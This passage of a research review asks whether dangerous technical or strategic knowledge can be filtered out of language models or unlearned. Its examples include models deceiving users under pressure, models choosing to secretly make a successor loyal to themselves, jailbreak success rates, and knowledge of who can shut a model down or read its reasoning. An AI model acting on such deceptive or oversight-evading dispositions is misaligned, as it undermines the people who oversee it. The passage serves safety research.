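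The earlier formula for the recovered share, (R − C) / (O − C), becomes less reliable the better T teaches V, because C gets closer to O and small errors in the scores change the result more. Suppose that after retraining on T, the original model scores O = 60% on V, the unlearned model R = 57%, and a never-taught model C = 55%. The recovered share is 2/5, or 40%, but a two-point error in R could lower it to zero or raise it to 80%.

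An experiment with chess suggests a partial solution. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and taught it to answer knight checks, which a player can never block. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on one part of a skill evidently doesn't always improve another, so a tester could hold out a part that wouldn't benefit. The rules of chess make such parts easy to identify. There is no equivalent list for security skills, though a scrambled task like the one Marosi and Antal used might still be a useful control.

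Few experiments filter such knowledge. In their tests of GRAM, Roland and colleagues withheld academic papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography. They left in ordinary code, which made up about 15% of the main training text. They measured how well the models predicted similar papers and averaged the result with results for other subjects. This tests how much a model has learned from security research, but a model could do badly on it and still be good at finding flaws in code.

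The closest experiment on a programming skill is Marosi and Antal's, which used the language Rust. They cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share in the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. When asked to complete short programs, the model produced code that compiled (that is, code the computer could translate and run) 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training both models on the ordinary mixture of text, for 13% as many tokens as before. Afterwards, the filtered model's rate was 37% and the unfiltered model's was 41%.

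Rust makes up only about 0.2% of that mixture, so the extra Rust text equaled roughly 0.03% of the model's earlier training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models about twice that share in hazardous biology papers, and those models did not catch up. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if the Rust model already knew how to program and lacked mainly syntax and names. Filtering out attack skill would probably be harder still, because attackers use the same programming languages as everyone else. No published experiment seems to have produced a model that is bad at attacks but still programs well.

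### Working out what was withheld

A model might also derive missing knowledge while answering a question. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue that a large model may rebuild dangerous knowledge by combining the harmless facts and reasoning steps that remain. They think this makes it very hard to guarantee that a removed capability won't return. They don't test this experimentally, but the argument is reasonable, since a model that can deduce that two people are siblings from their parents' names could presumably manage longer deductions too.

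However, reasoning can recover only what the remaining knowledge implies. It can't reveal a stranger's telephone number, for example. Much laboratory knowledge is partly like this, because it records how particular materials behaved when someone tested them. A strong reasoner could narrow the possibilities and suggest an experiment, but someone would still have to carry it out.

This kind of protection is much weaker in computer security. A program's flaws are in its code, so a model asked to examine the code often has the missing information in its prompt. If the model can also run the code, it can quickly replace withheld knowledge by trial and error, because each test takes seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days for a result. Stronger reasoning should therefore make a filter less effective sooner in computer security than in laboratory biology.

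Direct evidence is limited. The filtered language models described so far are small by current standards, and the experiments did not test what they could work out by reasoning at length. The larger chess models rebuilt more of the missing rule, while Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as size increases. These findings are compatible, because a filtered model can keep improving at the missing subject while an unfiltered model of the same size improves faster. Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones gain more from material specific to a subject.

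A direct test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same training in reasoning, then question both on the withheld subject without access to outside sources. If the filtered model's written answers improved with more reasoning time, and the gap between the two models narrowed, it would probably be deriving what it had never learned. No such test seems to have been published. It would also need to include tasks that require combining facts, since Li and colleagues point out that a model may have the relevant facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a working sequence. A filtered model with strong reasoning might be able to combine facts but lack some of the ones it needs.

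Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues recommend addressing this problem with controls around the finished model, such as classifiers that screen its answers. A classifier can catch a dangerous answer even if the model has just worked it out, which filtering the training text cannot do. But anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without the classifier.

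## Whether strategic knowledge is harder when both face the same tests

Almost all the evidence so far comes from technical subjects such as virology, medicine and programming. The claim that technical knowledge is easier to remove than strategic knowledge also needs evidence about how hard it is to remove knowledge of how to plan, persuade or deceive. It needs a clearer definition of "easier", too. Technical knowledge might be easier to measure, meaning researchers can tell more reliably how much of it a model has. It might be easier to suppress, so that it no longer shows in the model's answers. Or it might be easier to erase, so that the model can regain it only if someone supplies it again.

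A habit can be easy to measure and suppress but hard to erase. A program can count how often a model opens letters with "Dear Sir or Madam", and a little fine-tuning would stop the habit. Erasing the phrase from a model trained on millions of letters would be much harder.

### Why strategic knowledge might be harder to remove

The best argument for the asymmetry claim is that strategic knowledge runs through ordinary writing. Novels, court reports, advertisements and office emails all show people trying to influence each other, and a filter that removed them would remove most writing about people. Virology papers, by contrast, are a tiny share of the internet and use unusual words, so a word list could find them.

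*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this picture. It followed OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, as it learned to solve false-belief problems. In a typical problem, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, someone moves them while she is out, and the reader must say where she will look. The model began to beat chance after 12.5% of its pretraining, about 25 times later than it picked up basic features of language. The test items were not in the training data, so the model learned something about other people's beliefs from general text. The ability was fragile, though, as most of the larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true.

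That experiment doesn't identify which text the model learned from. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) leaves the question of which pretraining text improves such reasoning to future experiments. The ability plausibly comes from nearly all writing about people, but a few sources, such as fiction, might contribute most of it.

Models also need strategic knowledge for harmless purposes. A model has to recognise a fraud to refuse to help with it, and much of the knowledge it needs for that would also help it commit one. This is less of a problem for technical subjects. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models knew little medicine but still learned to refuse medical questions, because those questions contain medical words, whereas a request for help deceiving someone may contain only ordinary words.

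### What researchers can measure

WMDP tests technical hazard knowledge with a large set of questions that have agreed answers. Strategic knowledge also has benchmarks, but the best developed ones mostly test what a model knows about itself. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes the SAD benchmark, which tests whether a model knows what it is and what situation it is in. SAD has more than 13,000 questions, over three times as many as WMDP. *AwarenessBench* (2026) divides awareness into 15 functions. One of its tests checks whether a model recognises impossible claims about itself, and another compares what the model predicts it can answer with what it answers correctly.

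The second of these tests has a difficulty that WMDP lacks, because the right answer depends on the model. If a developer removes virology from a model, the true answer to "Can you answer questions about virology?" changes from yes to no. A researcher therefore can't use the same answer key before and after the removal, as they could for a question about the year the World Health Organization was founded.

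Persuasion is harder still to test with questions, since what works on one person may annoy another. The most informative recovery test, which retrains a model on some removed facts and checks whether unrelated ones return, also suits persuasion poorly. Training on ten examples of reassuring a hesitant customer would probably help with an eleventh, so a researcher couldn't tell whether retraining had restored the skill or taught it. Deeb and Roger name manipulating people alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks as knowledge worth removing, but their experiments covered dates, birthdays, general knowledge and WMDP.

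This difficulty affects only some strategic knowledge, and it also affects some technical knowledge. Knowing who runs a company's security team doesn't help anyone guess who runs its finances, so such facts would suit the test well. Exercises in finding software flaws would suit it poorly, and Deeb and Roger left them out. A multiple-choice test of strategic knowledge would also have WMDP's problem with low scores. Technical knowledge is easier to test mostly when measuring what knowledge a model has, and much less so when measuring what it has lost.

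### Filtering out toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues offer a reason why filtering might work better on technical knowledge. Their filter kept hazardous biology out of a model, but two other studies had found that filtering out harmful text could make models less safe. They speculate that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but fails for dispositions, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular.

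In one of the two studies, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then trained each model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals. A model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained only on text that scored 0 complied with 43.8%.

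Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they added harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% when they also added examples of refusals, and to 20.0% with moral lessons. These drops are good evidence that the added text helps. The five-point rise after strict filtering is weaker evidence that filtering hurts, because the filter also changed the mix of subjects.

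In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts.

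| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the 2.6 is less attractive than it looks. But weak steering did little damage to its predictions and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering.

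Their explanation is that a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so a rarely seen concept ends up sharing its direction with others. They measure this entanglement by

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

where v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1. If the directions for toxicity and for medical terms have a product of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from medical terms. In a small artificial model, adding more examples of a rare pattern reduced its entanglement.

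Li, Chen and colleagues also report that their steered 4chan model resisted jailbreaks better than the steered clean model, with attacks succeeding 38.5% of the time compared with 46%. On 200 prompts, that is 77 successes versus 92, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Before any safety measures were applied, the clean model was less toxic than the one trained on 4chan, but it responded less well to those measures later. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already found that filtering made models worse both at producing toxic text and at recognising it. The evidence suggests that filtering alone reduces a bad disposition somewhat and may make it harder to reduce further, so "filtering doesn't work on dispositions" is too strong a summary.

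O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered model resisted hostile fine-tuning slightly better than the unfiltered one, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the hypothesis, though the comparison involved only one pair of small models.

### Dispositions are not strategic knowledge

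Filtering may be good at removing strategic knowledge even if it is bad at removing dispositions. A child who lies about a broken vase is disposed to deceive but knows very little about how to do it, while a historian of financial fraud may know a great deal about deception and never deceive anyone. Toxicity is more like the child's lie, since writing an insult takes little knowledge. Planning a successful fraud takes a lot of knowledge, including who can approve a payment, what makes them suspicious and which excuses they will accept.

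So the toxicity studies provide little evidence about whether a filter could keep a model from learning how frauds work. They are more relevant to the side effects of filtering. If removing toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity, removing text about manipulation might make them worse at recognising manipulation.

O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't really distinguish technical from strategic knowledge, either. It predicts that filtering will work on knowledge that is precise and comes from few documents. That describes a strategic fact like the name of an AI company's head of security better than a technical skill like programming, which is neither precise nor confined to a few documents.

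### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied text closer to strategic knowledge. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister machines, from the pretraining data (about 9% of documents), then trained a second model of the same design on the rest. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

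They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The invented documents described situations like those in the first group of questions, but not like those in the second.

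| Training text | Questions matched to the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% in the first column may reflect indifference or confusion more than a preference for bad behaviour. The added stories of bad AIs also made no difference to scores on the other questions. The lower scores are more informative. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by nearly a third on the matched questions and by nearly half on the others. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, because a tendency to choose misaligned actions is a disposition.

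Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. The improvement on the matched questions came partly from direct teaching, because each question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation. But the improvement carried over to the other questions, and most of it remained after later training as an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline still made misaligned choices on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

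These experiments measured the models' choices, not their knowledge. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably lacks knowledge of the considerations behind deceptive behaviour, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that developers may still want to filter some strategic information, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning.

The study does show that a developer can filter out a strategic subject with little loss of general ability. After the same assistant training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests and the unfiltered one 49%. Tice and colleagues have published the models, so other researchers could write questions about how companies test and monitor AI, compare the two models' answers, and then retrain both on half of the facts. Some researchers have taken the first of these steps with a narrower subject, how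 an AI might subvert its overseers, and found that filtered models knew much less about it.

### Unlearning deception

Tang and Khanna tested the unlearning of deception with a method much like those used for hazardous biology. They used two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. In one example, QwQ is instructed to please the user, who guesses wrongly where Concorde was assembled. Its written reasoning includes the correct answer, the English town of Filton, but ends with a decision to agree with the user.

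The PACT method trains each model on cases it had answered correctly in a neutral setting but deceptively under pressure. The model learns to briefly acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning, decline to follow it, and then give its own honest answer. Deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1. Accuracy on general knowledge barely changed.

A simpler version of the method trained the models to answer as if the pressure weren't there. It removed deception about as well as PACT, but the models began to ignore their instructions in general. When asked to keep a secret, such as a surprise party, each model kept it in only 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 and 28 before the training. General benchmarks didn't detect this damage, just as they had largely missed the loss of harmless virology knowledge after RMU. PACT avoids most of the damage by including examples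 of legitimate instructions, and models trained with it kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets.

Tang and Khanna then retrained the PACT models for ten steps on deceptive answers to questions not used in the unlearning. Deception on other questions, as measured by an automatic check, rose from 2.9% to 71.8% in QwQ, about its original rate, and from 6.8% to 77.7% in R1, well above the original 63.1%. They conclude that unlearning removes deception as shallowly as it removes knowledge.

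Training on ten deceptive examples could also teach a model to deceive. To check this, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same training and looked at the questions those models had previously answered honestly. After the training, QwQ gave deceptive answers to 44% of these questions and R1 to 31%. These rates are well below those of the unlearned models, which suggests that most of the unlearned models' deception was returning rather than new. But the original models had already resisted the pressure on these questions, so deception may have been harder to produce there. Nobody has a model that never learned to deceive under pressure, which would be a better control.

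After harmless retraining, by contrast, deception stayed better suppressed than hazardous biology. With the simpler version of the method, deception was at 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in R1 after 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions. Ten harmless examples had been enough to restore most of an RMU-treated model's score on hazardous biology. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because training on honest answers reinforces the removal of deception, and harmless text about other subjects has no such effect on the removal of virology.

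Tang and Khanna made the removal harder to reverse by extending the simpler method with a term that simulates an attacker during unlearning. Deception stayed at 4.0% and 10.7% in the two models after ten steps of retraining on the original deceptive examples. But the protection failed in QwQ after 25 steps, and as a side effect, both models almost stopped mentioning the user in their written reasoning.

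Self-knowledge might return just as easily. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a very small change to a model's weights can enable it to describe tendencies it acquired in training, such as a taste for risk, without being told about them. The change to each weight matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs only 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The paper doesn't test whether such a change restores self-knowledge after unlearning. But if such a small change can create the ability, a developer who had removed it would have reason to worry that it could return.

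### A narrow strategic fact and a broad technical skill

Someone who accepts that tests make technical knowledge look more removable than it is could still argue that strategic knowledge is harder to remove, even if neither is easy. The tests should overstate the removal of strategic knowledge at least as much, because independent questions about it are harder to write, so a failure to remove it would be harder to detect. A model could also work out much of it from ordinary text about people.

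This is a good argument about persuasion, but it works less well for the narrow strategic facts that most removal proposals are about. Suppose a developer wants a model not to know which of a company's 5,000 employees can shut the model down. Identifying that person without any clues takes log₂(5,000), or about 12.3, bits of information, and general knowledge of people supplies almost none of it. Filtering should work about as well here as for an invented birthday if the name appears in few documents.

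Other strategic facts are easy to guess. Suppose the developer removes every statement that companies read their models' written reasoning, but the remaining text still makes this 90% likely. The uncertainty left is

H = −0.9 · log₂(0.9) − 0.1 · log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the filter withholds less than half a bit. A cautious model might behave as if someone were reading its reasoning anyway. The fact is precise and may come from few documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis requires, but removing it achieves little because the rest of the text implies it.

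In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger similarly distinguishes information that a model would find very hard to rediscover from information that it could probably work out given enough time. He thinks removing the second kind still helps if people monitor the model's reasoning, because the model would have to work it out where they could see. He doesn't expect this to last, since more capable models will be able to rediscover more.

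Models trained only on old text are an extreme example of filtering. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text published before 1930. Unless modern text slipped in, the model should contain no knowledge of AI companies and how they test their products, or of computer viruses and genetic engineering. But its training text includes novels, newspapers and case law, so it has presumably learned a great deal about lying, bargaining and flattery. The cut-off date removes narrow strategic and technical facts but leaves broad social skills.

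According to the same paper, telling a modern model to behave as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Some historical knowledge therefore gets through despite the instruction, much as knowledge of hazardous biology gets through other forms of suppression.

Documents that a filter misses can also have a disproportionate effect. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* reports an experiment in which models passed a test after training only on a description of it, with no worked examples. A filter for strategic facts would have to catch descriptions of a company's tests as well as the tests themselves.

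Broad technical skills are also a problem for the defence. Models learn to find flaws in software from ordinary code that developers want to keep, much as they learn persuasion from ordinary writing about people. There is no reason to think that the ability to find flaws would be easier to remove than persuasion.

Breadth alone doesn't determine whether knowledge can be removed, however. Medicine is a very broad subject, but Rathi and Radford were able to remove most of it from their models because it has its own vocabulary and a model can do most other things without it. Some strategic subjects may be similar, such as military doctrine or the technical literature on monitoring AI. Knowledge seems to be removable when a filter can find the text that teaches it and the remaining text doesn't imply it. Technical knowledge meets those conditions more often than strategic knowledge does, so the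 claim that strategic knowledge is harder to remove has some truth as a rough generalisation, but it is a poor guide to any particular case.

Nobody seems to have run the direct comparison. It would take a narrow fact and a broad skill from both technical and strategic knowledge, filter and unlearn all four, and retrain the resulting models in the same way. In the table, "supported" means that existing evidence favours technical knowledge, "unsupported" means that relevant evidence exists but does not favour it, and "untested" means that no experiment allows a fair comparison.

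| Technical knowledge is easier to... | With unlearning | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Unsupported: experts can test what a model knew before, but a low score doesn't show what it has lost | Supported for broad subjects: biology has agreed questions and models that never saw the material, while persuasion has neither |
| Suppress | Unsupported for behaviour, since deception fell to a few per cent; untested for strategic knowledge | Untested: filtering lowered both biology scores and misaligned choices, but those measures aren't comparable |
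| Erase | Unsupported: brief retraining restored both hazardous biology and deception | Untested: narrow facts should be about equally easy on both sides, and nobody has compared broad skills |
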